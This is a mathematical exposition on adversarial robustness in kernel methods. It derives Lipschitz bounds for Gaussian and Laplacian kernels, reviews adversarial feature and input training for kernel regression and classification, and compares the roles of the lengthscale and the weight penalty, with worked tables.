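By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an inner product is at most the product of the two lengths, so

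|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖ · d(x, x′),

where d is the kernel distance. Fiedler (2023), in *Lipschitz and Hölder continuity in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, calls this a folklore result and states it in terms of smoothness: every function in the space is Lipschitz with respect to the kernel distance, and its norm is a Lipschitz constant. For the linear kernel, d is the ordinary distance and the bound is the dual-norm rule for L2 perturbations.

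The earlier example with two training points reaches the bound exactly. The function that equals +1 at x₁ and −1 at x₂ has a squared norm of 2/(1 − κ), and the squared kernel distance between the points is 2(1 − κ). The norm times the distance is therefore 2, which is the difference between the function's values at the two points.

The bound is useful only if nearby inputs are also close in kernel distance. Xu and colleagues give the extreme example of a kernel that equals 1 for identical inputs and 0 otherwise. Any two different inputs are then √2 apart in kernel distance, however similar they are. An SVM with this kernel can fit its training set, but it assigns every new input to the same class, so its test error can stay at 50% whatever the penalty.

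### Gaussian and Laplacian kernels

Both derivations use the inequality 1 − e^(−t) ≤ t. For the Gaussian kernel and two inputs at a distance r,

d² = 2(1 − exp(−r²/2ℓ²)) ≤ r²/ℓ²,

so d ≤ r/ℓ, and the Lipschitz constant of f is at most ‖f‖/ℓ. For the Laplacian kernel,

d² = 2(1 − exp(−r/ℓ)) ≤ 2r/ℓ,

so d ≤ √(2r/ℓ). The square root makes this bound much weaker at short distances. Dividing r by 100 divides the Gaussian bound by 100 but the Laplacian bound only by 10.

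| Distance r | Largest change allowed, Gaussian | Largest change allowed, Laplacian |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01ℓ | 0.010‖f‖ | 0.141‖f‖ |
| 0.1ℓ | 0.100‖f‖ | 0.436‖f‖ |
| 0.5ℓ | 0.485‖f‖ | 0.887‖f‖ |
| ℓ | 0.887‖f‖ | 1.124‖f‖ |
| 2ℓ | 1.315‖f‖ | 1.315‖f‖ |

Fiedler proves more generally that if a kernel is Lipschitz in each argument with constant L, its functions satisfy |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖√(2Lr). The Laplacian kernel has L = 1/ℓ, which gives the bound above. A kernel can therefore be Lipschitz even though its function space contains functions that are not. The Gaussian kernel gives a tighter bound because it is flat at its peak, where 1 − k shrinks in proportion to r² instead of r.

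The bound also limits how little an adversary can move an input and still change its predicted class. To flip the prediction of a classifier without an offset, the adversary must change the score by at least |f(x)|, which requires a kernel distance of at least |f(x)|/‖f‖. If that ratio is 0.1, the input must move by at least 0.1ℓ under a Gaussian kernel, but the bound guarantees only 0.005ℓ under a Laplacian kernel. The ratio cannot exceed 1 when k(x, x) = 1, so the bound never guarantees more than 1.18ℓ for the Gaussian kernel. A longer lengthscale does not necessarily increase the guaranteed distance, because it also changes the norm of the learned function.

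### How far real functions stay below the bound

Equality in the Cauchy–Schwarz step requires f to point in the same direction as k(·, x) − k(·, x′). For any pair of inputs x and x′, some function in the space does. A trained function is usually not aligned with this difference for any small change from x to x′ that an adversary can make.

The function f = k(·, x₁), a kernel centred on one training input, has a norm of 1. With a Laplacian kernel, it can change by at most 0.00995 over a distance of 0.01ℓ, about a fourteenth of the bound. With a Gaussian kernel, it can change by at most 0.0061 over the same distance, against a bound of 0.01. This function is therefore 1.6 times as sensitive with the Laplacian kernel as with the Gaussian, although the Laplacian bound is 14 times as large.

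A trained Laplacian machine is a finite sum of kernels, so its Lipschitz constant is finite, at most Σ|αᵢ|/ℓ, but the norm alone does not limit that constant. Suppose two training inputs with labels +1 and −1 are 0.01ℓ apart. Fitting both exactly requires a norm of 200 with the Gaussian kernel but only about 14 with the Laplacian, so a norm penalty discourages this steep jump far less with the Laplacian.

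The bound can also be loose because the norm adds up roughness over the whole input space, while an adversary moves an input only locally. For example, suppose a Gaussian kernel machine has 10,000 training inputs, all many lengthscales apart, each with a coefficient of 1 or −1. Its norm is about 100, so the bound allows the output to change by about 10 when an input moves by 0.1ℓ. But at most one kernel is appreciably above zero at any point, so the output can change by at most about 0.06.

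Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, raise a similar objection to global Lipschitz constants in general. An ideal robust classifier would be nearly constant over large regions and change sharply between them, so its Lipschitz constant would reflect only the sharp transitions. They instead bound the gradient within a ball around each input. Suppose the predicted class scores m higher than another class, and the gradient of that difference has a dual norm of at most G everywhere within a radius R of the input. Then no perturbation with norm smaller than both R and m/G can give the other class the higher score.

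For Gaussian kernels and L2 perturbations, they write the squared gradient as a sum over pairs of training inputs and bound each pair separately. They acknowledge that the resulting bound is pessimistic, because the pairs may not all reach their worst values at the same point. In their experiments with neural networks, the local bounds on the gradient were up to 8 times smaller than the global ones.

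### Perturbing features instead of inputs

A kernel method is linear in its features, so the analysis of linear models also applies when an adversary perturbs the feature vectors. In the kernel version of their SVM theorem, Xu and colleagues let the adversary add a vector uᵢ to the features of each training example, where the lengths ‖uᵢ‖ sum to at most c. The RKHS norm is its own dual, so the worst-case hinge loss is the ordinary hinge loss plus c‖f‖, where ‖f‖ excludes the offset.

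As in the linear case, the penalised loss equals the worst-case loss only if no classifier separates the training data, here in feature space. The Gaussian kernel, the most common choice, can separate any set of distinct inputs, so its penalised loss is only an upper bound on the worst case.

Xu and colleagues then relate feature perturbations to input perturbations. Under a Gaussian kernel, moving an input by r moves its feature vector by at most r/ℓ. A model that withstands every feature perturbation of length r/ℓ therefore withstands every input perturbation of length r. The converse fails because most feature perturbations correspond to no input. A Gaussian kernel gives every input a feature vector of length 1, so a perturbation that lengthens the vector cannot come from a change to the input.

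Xu and colleagues nevertheless claim in an appendix that, for kernels that depend only on distance, the two adversaries can raise a score by exactly the same amount. The single Gaussian kernel f = k(·, x₁) is a counterexample. At x₁ the score is already at its maximum of 1, so no input perturbation can raise it, but a feature perturbation of length 0.1 can raise it to 1.1. The proof assumes that the feature vectors of inputs come arbitrarily close to every point of the feature space, but only weighted sums of these vectors do.

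### Regression with adversarial features

Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, use feature perturbations to train kernel regression. Their adversary has a separate budget δ for each example, so it can add any vector u with ‖u‖ ≤ δ to the features of x. The prediction can then change by up to δ‖f‖ in either direction, so the worst squared error has the same form as in linear adversarial training, with the RKHS norm in place of the dual norm of the weights:

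(|y − f(x)| + δ‖f‖)².

The worst case therefore has an exact formula, and the training objective is convex in f.

The loss also bounds the damage from input perturbations. If an adversary moves x to a point within a kernel distance of δ, the resulting change in features is one of the allowed vectors u, so the maximum over all allowed vectors is at least as large as the maximum over those perturbations.

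To find the corresponding input radius for a Gaussian kernel, set the squared kernel distance to at most δ²:

2(1 − exp(−r²/2ℓ²)) ≤ δ²

exp(−r²/2ℓ²) ≥ 1 − δ²/2

r ≤ ℓ√(2 ln(2/(2 − δ²))).

For small δ this is close to δℓ. With γ = 1/(2ℓ²), it becomes √((1/γ) ln(2/(2 − δ²))). Ribeiro and colleagues' table of radii has δ where this derivation gives δ². The discrepancy begins in their appendix, which omits the square root by setting the kernel distance to 2 − 2k(x, x′). It also affects their radius for the Laplacian kernel (which they call exponential), which should be ℓ ln(2/(2 − δ²)).

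| Feature budget δ | Gaussian radius, derived | Gaussian radius, printed | Laplacian radius, derived | Laplacian radius, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010ℓ | 0.100ℓ | 0.00005ℓ | 0.005ℓ |
| 0.1 | 0.100ℓ | 0.320ℓ | 0.005ℓ | 0.051ℓ |
| 0.5 | 0.517ℓ | 0.759ℓ | 0.134ℓ | 0.288ℓ |

As a check, two inputs 0.320ℓ apart have a Gaussian kernel distance of 0.316, well above a budget of 0.1. The printed formula gives too large a guaranteed radius for every δ below 1. The theorem is unaffected because it uses the kernel distance directly.

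Ribeiro and colleagues also cover models that add up functions from several kernels. Their adversary must stay within δ in every kernel's feature space, and the term δ‖f‖ becomes δ times the sum of the functions' norms. If all the kernels are Gaussian, the narrowest one determines the guaranteed input radius.

### Solving the problem by repeated ridge regression

The new loss is a squared sum, whereas kernel ridge regression needs a sum of squares. For positive numbers a and b, an identity connects them:

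(a + b)² = the minimum of a²/η + b²/(1 − η) over η between 0 and 1.

The minimum is at η = a/(a + b). (The paper prints the reciprocal of this value.) Applying the identity to each example, with a = |yᵢ − f(xᵢ)| and b = δ‖f‖, turns the objective into weighted kernel ridge regression. If rᵢ is the residual of example i, its weight and the ridge penalty are

wᵢ = 1 + δ‖f‖/|rᵢ|  and  λ = δ² + δ × (mean absolute residual)/‖f‖.

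The algorithm starts with equal weights and λ = δ, solves the ridge problem, recalculates the weights and λ from the solution, and repeats. For example, with δ = 0.1, ‖f‖ = 2 and residuals of 0.1 and 1, the weights are 3 and 1.2 and λ is 0.0375. The weighted ridge objective is then 0.765, which equals the average of (0.1 + 0.2)² and (1 + 0.2)².

Examples that the model already fits well receive the largest weights. A residual of zero would give an infinite weight, so the practical version adds a small constant, which also guarantees convergence. Each round takes time proportional to n³ with a standard solver, and Ribeiro and colleagues report that a few rounds are usually enough.

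### Choosing the budget without knowing the noise

Suppose the outputs equal a true function of norm R plus noise of standard deviation σ. In theory, λ for kernel ridge regression should be proportional to (σ/R)/√n, so setting it requires knowing the ratio of noise to signal. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that adversarial training achieves an error bound of the same order, σR/√n, with δ proportional to 1/√n regardless of the noise level. If λ is also set proportional to 1/√n regardless of the noise level, the bound for kernel ridge regression is of order (σ² + R²)/√n. When R is ten times σ, this bound is about ten times larger than the one for adversarial training, ignoring constants.

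As in linear adversarial training, noisier outputs produce larger residuals, which strengthen the penalty. Once the fit is good, the mean absolute residual is about 0.8σ for normally distributed noise, and ‖f‖ is close to R. The second term of the algorithm's λ is then about 0.8δσ/R, which is proportional to σ, as recommended.

These bounds apply to predictions at the unperturbed training inputs. A budget δ that shrinks as 1/√n is also a poor choice against an adversary whose strength does not depend on training set size, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest keeping δ fixed when robustness is the aim.

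### Results on clean and attacked data

On clean data, the default δ performed about as well as kernel ridge regression with a cross-validated λ on five standard datasets. It did worse on a synthetic function with jumps. With a Matérn kernel of ν = 5/2, its error fell in proportion to n^(−0.37), compared with n^(−0.63) for cross-validated ridge regression, so ten times as much data would reduce the error by a factor of 2.3 instead of 4.3. On a smooth function, the two methods improved at similar rates.

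The table gives the R² on test data, where 1 is a perfect prediction, 0 is no better than predicting the mean, and a negative value is worse. Each cell shows the R² for adversarial feature training with the default δ, followed by the R² for cross-validated kernel ridge regression.

| Dataset | No attack | L2 budget 0.1 | L∞ budget 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone age | 0.57, 0.57 | 0.39, 0.26 | 0.13, −0.16 |
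| Wine quality | 0.39, 0.38 | 0.28, 0.20 | 0.06, −0.17 |
| US crime | 0.65, 0.65 | 0.63, 0.61 | 0.44, 0.21 |
| Diabetes | 0.38, 0.38 | 0.31, 0.29 | 0.20, 0.15 |
| Pollution and mortality | 0.70, 0.68 | 0.66, 0.62 | 0.58, 0.49 |

Adversarial feature training performed better under attack on all five datasets, without visibly worse performance on clean data, but the differences on the small diabetes and pollution datasets are well within the reported variation. Ribeiro and colleagues chose the kernel width for each method by cross-validation, so different widths may explain part of the gain.

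A larger budget did not always help. On the abalone data, fixing δ at 0.1 raised the R² under the L∞ attack to 0.30 but lowered the R² without an attack to 0.38. On the crime data, the same budget gave an R² of 0.36 under attack and 0.45 without one, both worse than the default.

The guarantee does not fully explain the improvements. With δ fixed at 0.01, the abalone model had an R² of 0.18 under the L∞ attack. That attack can move the eight features by an L2 distance of 0.28. With a Gaussian kernel, the guarantee covers a change that large only if the lengthscale is at least 28, but the widest kernel in the search had a lengthscale of about 22.

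Models trained directly against input perturbations did worse than adversarial feature training and barely better than ridge regression. On the abalone data, the version trained against L∞ perturbations had an R² of −0.11 under the L∞ attack. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that the feature-space problem is easier to optimise. The comparison is weak evidence of how well input-space training could work if its optimisation problem were solved accurately. The paper also gives two values for the training budget, 0.05 in the text and 0.1 in the table.

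### Training against input perturbations

Input-space training is hard partly because f(x + p) is not concave in the perturbation p, so finding the worst perturbation of even one example can require a search with many local maxima. The best function may also no longer be a sum of kernels at the training inputs. The representer theorem, which guarantees that form, assumes that the loss depends only on the values of f at the training inputs, but an adversary can move an input anywhere within its budget. Yadav and colleagues list a representer theorem for exact robust training as an open problem.

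They approximate the problem for small perturbations. If an input moves by p, the score changes by approximately ∇f(x)·p, and by Hölder's inequality the largest such change is ε times the dual norm of the gradient. Multiplying by the slope of the loss gives the increase in loss, but this product is not convex in f. Yadav and colleagues therefore replace the slope with its largest possible value, which is 1 for the logistic loss. For two classes and L∞ perturbations, their objective is

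Σ loss(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) + ε Σ ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₁ + (λ/2)‖f‖².

In a linear model the gradient is w everywhere, so the middle term is an ordinary L1 penalty. In general, as in the linear case, the term does not depend on how well the model classifies each example. At yf(x) = 5 the slope of the logistic loss is only 0.0067, so the objective overstates the effect of a small attack on that example by a factor of about 150.

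Hein and Andriushchenko had earlier proposed a regulariser for kernel methods and neural networks that penalises differences between the gradients of the class scores. It uses differences because a perturbation that raises all scores equally does not change the decision.

The gradient penalty restores a finite solution. Each component of the gradient at a training input is also an inner product of f with a fixed function, the derivative of the kernel at that input. The argument behind the representer theorem then applies again, with these derivatives included:

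f(x) = Σᵢ [αᵢ k(x, xᵢ) + βᵢ · ∇k(x, xᵢ)],

where the gradient is with respect to xᵢ. For the Gaussian kernel, the derivative term is βᵢ·(x − xᵢ)/ℓ² times k(x, xᵢ). It is zero at xᵢ but has a slope there, so it can flatten the function around a training input without changing the score at that input. The proof requires a twice-differentiable kernel, which excludes the Laplacian because of its sharp peak.

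To train the model, Yadav and colleagues write ε‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₁ as the maximum of ∇f(xᵢ)·pᵢ over perturbations pᵢ with coordinates between −ε and ε. At each step, the algorithm takes a random batch of examples. For each example, it adjusts αᵢ in proportion to the difference between the label (0 or 1) and the predicted probability, and subtracts a multiple of pᵢ from βᵢ. It also moves pᵢ along the current gradient and clips each coordinate to [−ε, ε]. The published updates omit the RKHS penalty term, which is equivalent to setting λ = 0, but the convergence guarantee requires a positive λ.

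For 60,000 images of 784 pixels, the extra terms increase the number of coefficients in a two-class model from 60,000 to 47 million. With ten classes, the general solution would have 471 million. Yadav and colleagues prove that, before the slope of the loss is replaced by its maximum, some optimal solution has a simpler form with about 48 million coefficients. They impose this form on the final model by projecting the model back to it every few passes through the data. This constraint makes the problem non-convex again.

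The gradient approximation can underestimate the damage, unlike the feature-space loss. The table shows this for a single Gaussian kernel with a score of 1 at its centre. It gives results at the centre, where the gradient is zero, and at a distance of ℓ from the centre, where the gradient is steepest.

| Starting point | Perturbation | True drop in score | Gradient estimate | Feature-space bound |
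|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 0.1ℓ | 0.005 | 0 | 0.100 |
| Centre | ℓ | 0.393 | 0 | 0.887 |
| Steepest point | 0.1ℓ | 0.060 | 0.061 | 0.100 |
| Steepest point | ℓ | 0.471 | 0.607 | 0.887 |

Whether this matters for images depends on the lengthscale. Yadav and colleagues trained against L∞ perturbations of 8/255, whose L2 length can reach 0.88 on a 784-pixel image. They searched lengthscales from 0.5 to 4 for the kernel logistic regression. At ℓ = 4, a perturbation of that length lowers the score at the centre of a kernel by 0.02, so the gradient estimate of zero is nearly right. At ℓ = 0.5, it lowers the score by 0.79.

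In their experiments on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing, adversarial training made Gaussian kernel logistic regression more robust. They also took 388 images that every model had classified correctly and searched for the smallest L∞ perturbation that would make each model misclassify them. The adversarially trained kernel machine was the most robust in this test, but of the 13 models they compared on the full ten-class task, it had the lowest accuracy on unaltered images.

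## How a fixed lengthscale differs from a weight penalty

With a Gaussian kernel, the Lipschitz constant of a kernel machine is at most ‖f‖/ℓ. This suggests that the learned function can be made smoother either by raising λ, so that training returns a function with a smaller norm, or by choosing a longer ℓ.

Unlike the penalty, the lengthscale takes effect before any training, because it determines how input distance converts into kernel distance. Two inputs that are 0.1 apart have a kernel distance of 0.20 at ℓ = 0.5 and 0.05 at ℓ = 2, regardless of their labels or the value of λ. In *Killing Four Birds with one Gaussian Process*, Grosse, Smith and Backes (2018) set the lengthscale before training instead of optimising it, which lets them decide in advance how curved the decision function will be.

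### One control for a linear kernel

For the linear kernel x·x′/ℓ², the distinction disappears. The feature vector of x is x/ℓ, so the function w·x has the weights ℓw in feature space and an RKHS norm of ℓ‖w‖₂. The penalty in the training objective is therefore

λ‖f‖² = λℓ²‖w‖₂².

With a linear kernel, a lengthscale ℓ only multiplies the effective penalty by ℓ². A model with ℓ = 3 and λ = 0.1 is the same as one with ℓ = 1 and λ = 0.9, and without a penalty ℓ has no effect on the fit. Smith and colleagues plot the penalty of a logistic regression next to the lengthscale of a Gaussian process as two forms of regularisation, but with a linear kernel they would be the same form.

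The height of a kernel is similarly redundant, even for a Gaussian kernel. Multiplying the kernel by a constant a leaves the same functions in its space, as *Adaptive Learning in Cartesian Product of Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2014) notes, and only changes their norms. It divides every squared norm by a, which has the same effect as dividing λ by a. The factor 1/ℓ² in a linear kernel is just a height, but in a Gaussian kernel ℓ is inside the exponential, and no change to λ can reproduce its effect.

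### The lengthscale changes which functions are available

Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2006) showed in *An explicit description of the reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* that the spaces of Gaussian kernels with different widths are nested. Every function in the space for a long lengthscale ℓ also belongs to the space for any shorter one, which contains other functions as well. Lengthening ℓ therefore removes functions and, as *Approximation beats concentration* (2018) points out, adds none.

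*Further properties of Gaussian Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Minh, 2012) shows that, in the notation used here, a Gaussian bump exp(−r²/2s²) belongs to the space for lengthscale ℓ only if its width s is greater than ℓ/√2. At ℓ = 1, the space contains bumps of width 0.8 but not bumps of width 0.7. A weight penalty, by contrast, discourages some functions but excludes none, because enough data can always outweigh the penalty.

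A function that belongs to both spaces has a different norm in each. When ℓ falls to ℓ′, the norm can rise by a factor of up to (ℓ/ℓ′)^(d/2) for inputs with d features, and Steinwart and colleagues prove that no smaller bound holds for every function. *Direct Regret Optimization in Bayesian Optimization* (2025) restates the bound for kernels with a separate lengthscale for each feature. For a bump of width 1 in one dimension, a Fourier transform calculation gives a squared norm of 1/(ℓ√(2 − ℓ²)).

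| ℓ | Norm of the bump | Bound on its slope, ‖f‖/ℓ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.66 | 26.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.23 | 2.46 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.2 | 1.06 | 0.88 |
| 1.4 | 1.89 | 1.35 |
| 1.42 | not in the space | none |

The bump is the same function in every row, with a steepest slope of 0.61. Its RKHS norm changes only because the kernel's lengthscale does. Two models with equal RKHS norms but different lengthscales may therefore have very different slopes, and comparing their norms does little to show which is more robust.

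Pagliana, Rudi and colleagues (2020) note in *Interpolation and Learning with Scale Dependent Kernels* that a Matérn kernel, including the Laplacian, has the same functions in its space at every lengthscale, and only their norms differ. The lengthscale ℓ is still a separate control from λ, because increasing ℓ raises the norms of some functions more than others.

Steinwart and colleagues also prove that a function in a Gaussian space cannot be constant on any region, however small, unless it is zero everywhere. Functions in this space can therefore only approximate the ideal robust score that Hein and Andriushchenko describe, which is nearly constant over large regions and changes sharply between them. With a longer lengthscale, the approximation requires a larger norm.

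### Why fitting the same labels takes a larger norm

Let K be the n × n matrix of kernel values between the training inputs, with eigenvalues eⱼ and unit eigenvectors uⱼ. The smallest squared norm that fits the labels y exactly is

yᵀK⁻¹y = Σⱼ (uⱼ·y)²/eⱼ.

Each eigenvector is a pattern of labels over the training set, and fitting a pattern with a small eigenvalue requires a large weight norm. The eigenvalues add up to n because every input has a similarity of 1 to itself. As ℓ grows, the similarities approach 1, the eigenvalue for the constant pattern approaches n, and the others approach zero. Labels that differ between inputs contain some of those other patterns, so once the kernel is wide enough, the norm needed to fit them rises with ℓ.

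Constant labels are an exception. For two inputs with similarity κ, fitting the label +1 to both takes a squared norm of 2/(1 + κ), which falls from 2 towards 1 as the kernel widens and κ rises from 0 towards 1. Fitting opposite labels takes 2/(1 − κ), which grows without limit.

The same eigenvalues determine how strongly λ smooths. Kernel ridge regression multiplies the component of the labels along uⱼ by

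eⱼ/(eⱼ + nλ),

which has the same form as the factor in linear ridge regression. If λ stays constant while ℓ grows, every eigenvalue that shrinks moves its factor closer to zero. Barthelmé, Amblard and colleagues (2022), in *Gaussian Process Regression in the Flat Limit*, use the sum of these factors as the effective number of degrees of freedom. A longer lengthscale at constant λ is thus a stronger penalty on everything except the nearly constant patterns.

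How fast the eigenvalues shrink depends on the kernel. For two inputs at distance 1 with opposite labels, the relevant eigenvalue is 1 − κ, which is about 1/(2ℓ²) for a wide Gaussian kernel and about 1/ℓ for a wide Laplacian. So doubling ℓ has about the same effect on the fit as multiplying λ by 4 in the Gaussian case and by 2 in the Laplacian case.

According to Pagliana and colleagues, most theory of kernel ridge regression is about λ, with the kernel fixed, whereas practitioners tune both. They study the case λ = 0, where the lengthscale ℓ alone controls how stable the fit is. For Matérn kernels, their lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix peaks when ℓ is close to the smallest distance between training inputs.

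### Two points: a flatter function with the same boundary

The example has two training inputs, at 0 and 1, with labels +1 and −1. The table gives the exact fit for a Gaussian kernel, then the kernel ridge regression fit with nλ = 0.1.

| ℓ | Norm, exact fit | Bound ‖f‖/ℓ | Steepest slope, exact fit | Scores at the inputs, nλ = 0.1 | Steepest slope, nλ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.41 | 5.66 | 2.58 | ±0.91 | 2.34 |
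| 0.5 | 1.52 | 3.04 | 2.81 | ±0.90 | 2.51 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.24 | ±0.80 | 1.79 |
| 4 | 8.06 | 2.02 | 2.02 | ±0.24 | 0.47 |

In the exact fit, the norm is close to 2ℓ for large ℓ, so the bound approaches 2 rather than zero. The bound cannot fall below 2, because a function that falls from +1 to −1 over a distance of 1 must have a slope of at least 2 somewhere. Increasing ℓ from 1 to 4 reduces the steepest slope by only a tenth. At shorter lengthscales, the bound still falls steadily as ℓ increases, but the true steepest slope does not.

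With a constant penalty, the same change cuts the slope by almost three quarters, but it also cuts the scores at the training inputs by nearly as much, from 0.80 to 0.24.

The decision boundary stays at 0.5 in every row of the table. Reflecting the line about its midpoint swaps the two labels, so the learned function must satisfy f(1 − x) = −f(x), and f(0.5) is zero for every ℓ and every finite λ. An adversary therefore always has to move either training input by 0.5 to change its predicted class, even though the output sensitivity of the model with nλ = 0.1 changes fivefold over the table.

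### Three points: the boundary moves

If the inputs are 0, 1 and 2, with labels +1, −1 and +1, the squared norm of the exact fit is 1 + 2/(1 − κ)², where κ is again the similarity of inputs at distance 1.

| ℓ | Norm | Bound ‖f‖/ℓ | Size of the slope at 0 and 2 | Distance from an outer input to the boundary | Distance from the middle input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.92 | 3.83 | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
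| 1 | 3.73 | 3.73 | 2.48 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 12.1 | 6.04 | 3.53 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 46.0 | 11.5 | 3.88 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| ℓ → ∞ | no limit | no limit | 4 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

The last row follows from a theorem that Driscoll and Fornberg proved in 2002 and Barthelmé and colleagues extended. Exact interpolation with a Gaussian kernel tends to polynomial interpolation as the kernel widens. The polynomial through these three points is 2(x − 1)² − 1, whose slope has magnitude 4 at both ends.

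In this example, a longer lengthscale makes the function steeper at the outer inputs and moves the boundary closer to them and farther from the middle input. Which class gains distance from the boundary therefore depends on how the data are arranged.

The norm bound, which grows in proportion to ℓ, covers the whole line, so it looks too pessimistic when compared only with the slope between the training inputs, which never exceeds 4. The parabola keeps getting steeper outside the data, and at ℓ = 4 the learned function reaches a slope of about 6.9 to the left of 0 before it eventually flattens. Smith and colleagues found the same effect with a lengthscale of 2 on three-dimensional data, where the maxima and minima of their function lay outside the input domain. If inputs have natural limits, an adversary cannot use the slopes beyond them.

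The polynomial limit is a property of the Gaussian kernel. According to Barthelmé and colleagues, fits with kernels of limited smoothness tend to splines instead. With a Laplacian kernel, the exact fit through the three points approaches straight line segments of slope −2 and +2, and the boundaries stay at 0.5 and 1.5 for every ℓ.

Adding a penalty shows most clearly that there are two controls. Solving kernel ridge regression for this example with a Gaussian kernel shows that the middle input gets a positive score, and so the wrong class, once nλ exceeds

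(1 − κ²)²/(2κ − 1),

provided that κ is above ½. The score is then positive everywhere, and the classifier has become constant.

| ℓ | Largest nλ that keeps a region for the middle class |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | no limit |
| 1 | 1.88 |
| 2 | 0.064 |
| 4 | 0.0039 |

When ℓ is below 0.85, κ is below ½ and no penalty can remove the middle class. At ℓ = 0.5, raising λ from zero towards infinity moves the left boundary only from 0.476 to 0.505, while the scores shrink towards zero. At ℓ = 2, a penalty of nλ = 0.1 already makes the classifier constant. The outer inputs then have infinite decision distance, and the middle input is misclassified even without an attack.

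### What a very wide kernel becomes

In the last table, doubling ℓ from 2 to 4 divides the largest nλ by about 16, and each further doubling would do the same. With a linear kernel, the factor would be 4. The factors differ because the eigenvalues for different patterns of labels shrink at different rates as ℓ grows. For the three inputs above and a wide Gaussian kernel, the eigenvalue is close to 3 for the constant pattern, about 2/ℓ² for the straight-line pattern (−1, 0, 1), and about 1/(3ℓ⁴) for the curved pattern (1, −2, 1).

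How quickly λ shrinks therefore determines which parts of the fitted function remain as ℓ grows. If λ is fixed, only the constant part remains. If λ shrinks in proportion to 1/ℓ², the model also keeps a penalised linear part but loses the curve. If λ shrinks in proportion to 1/ℓ⁴, the model keeps the curve too. Barthelmé and colleagues prove more generally that Gaussian process regression with a Gaussian kernel tends to polynomial regression, with the degree determined by the amount of regularisation.

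For SVMs, Keerthi and Lin (2003), in *Asymptotic Behaviors of Support Vector Machines with Gaussian Kernel*, had already proved the linear case. They start from the expansion of a wide Gaussian kernel,

k(x, x′) ≈ 1 − ‖x‖²/2ℓ² − ‖x′‖²/2ℓ² + x·x′/ℓ².

An SVM with an offset has coefficients that sum to zero over the training set. In the training objective this cancels every term that depends on at most one of the two inputs. Only x·x′/ℓ² remains, which is the linear kernel from the start of this comparison, and ℓ again does nothing but rescale the penalty. The SVM behaves like a linear SVM with

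C̃ = C/ℓ².

If C grows in proportion to ℓ², C̃ is constant and the classifier converges to that linear SVM as ℓ increases. If C stays fixed instead, C̃ goes to zero and the classifier assigns every input to the class with more training examples.

The approximation is good once the kernel is much wider than the data. If no two inputs are more than 1 apart and ℓ = 10, the kernel varies by up to 0.005 and the neglected terms are at most about 0.0000125. An SVM with ℓ = 10 and C = 100 is then nearly the same as the linear SVM with C = 1, as is one with ℓ = 100 and C = 10,000. The formulas for linear models therefore hold approximately for both, and increasing ℓ further while keeping C/ℓ² fixed changes almost nothing.

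Keerthi and Lin used the result to speed up tuning. They first found the best C̃ for a linear SVM and then searched only along the line C = C̃ℓ². On ten classification datasets, they tried 54 settings this way instead of the 441 in a full grid. The test error was the same on five datasets, lower on two and higher on three, and the largest increase was from 11.3% to 12.5%.

### Choosing the lengthscale to limit the slope

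One could choose ℓ specifically to make the function flat. Allerbo and Jörnsten (2022), in *Bandwidth Selection for Gaussian Kernel Ridge Regression via Jacobian Control*, do this with an approximate formula for the size of the Jacobian, which for a single output is the gradient. The idea comes from neural networks, where penalising the Jacobian can improve generalisation. They observe that for a linear model this penalty is exactly the ridge penalty.

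Their derivation splits the slope into two factors. The steepest slope of a single Gaussian kernel is 1/(ℓ√e), which falls as ℓ grows. The coefficients of the kernels, on the other hand, can be as large as 1/(e + nλ) allows, where e is the smallest eigenvalue of K, and this factor rises as ℓ grows. After replacing e with an estimate, they obtain a slope proportional to

(1/ℓ) · 1/(n exp(−(πℓ/2h)²) + nλ), with h = L/((n − 1)^(1/d) − 1).

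Here L is the largest distance between any two training inputs, and h is roughly the distance between neighbouring inputs when they fill a cube evenly.

- With λ = 0, the estimated slope is very large for short and for long kernels, and it has a single minimum at ℓ = 0.45h.
- With λ between 0 and about 0.45, a minimum remains near that value, but beyond it the slope rises to a peak and then falls to zero.
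- With a larger λ, the slope falls steadily as ℓ grows.

Allerbo and Jörnsten choose the minimum near 0.45h where it exists. This minimum is not very sensitive to λ, which moves it by a factor of at most √3. They avoid very long lengthscales, where a penalised slope approaches zero, because the function there is too simple to fit the data.

The two worked examples behave much as the formula predicts. With two points, h and the recommended ℓ are both infinite, and the bound ‖f‖/ℓ fell at every step. With three points, the formula gives ℓ = 0.90, and the bound is smallest at ℓ ≈ 0.72.

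Allerbo and Jörnsten compared their method for choosing ℓ with generalised cross-validation and maximum marginal likelihood on five regression datasets. Maximum marginal likelihood picks the ℓ that makes the training outputs most probable under a Gaussian process. The table gives the mean R² on test data.

| Dataset | Jacobian formula | Cross-validation | Marginal likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspen fibres | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
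| Appliance energy use | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| California housing | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Protein structure | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| UK black smoke | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 |

The formula took less than a millisecond, and the other methods took minutes. It was clearly less accurate than cross-validation on two datasets.

The formula has weaknesses as a tool for robustness. It does not guarantee any particular slope, because it combines an upper bound on one factor with a lower bound on the other, although it followed the true slope fairly well in Allerbo and Jörnsten's plots. It also depends heavily on the assumption that the inputs fill a cube. For 60,000 images of 784 pixels, it gives a lengthscale 32 times the largest distance between any two images, which would make the model practically linear or constant. Allerbo and Jörnsten avoid this problem in a version that replaces h with the median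 distance to the nearest neighbour. They did not test any of their models against attacks.

### When the data determine the lengthscale

In most applications, software fits ℓ to the training data, usually by marginal likelihood or cross-validation. After training, ℓ is constant and an adversary who alters a test input cannot change it, so the norm-times-distance bound holds with the fitted value.

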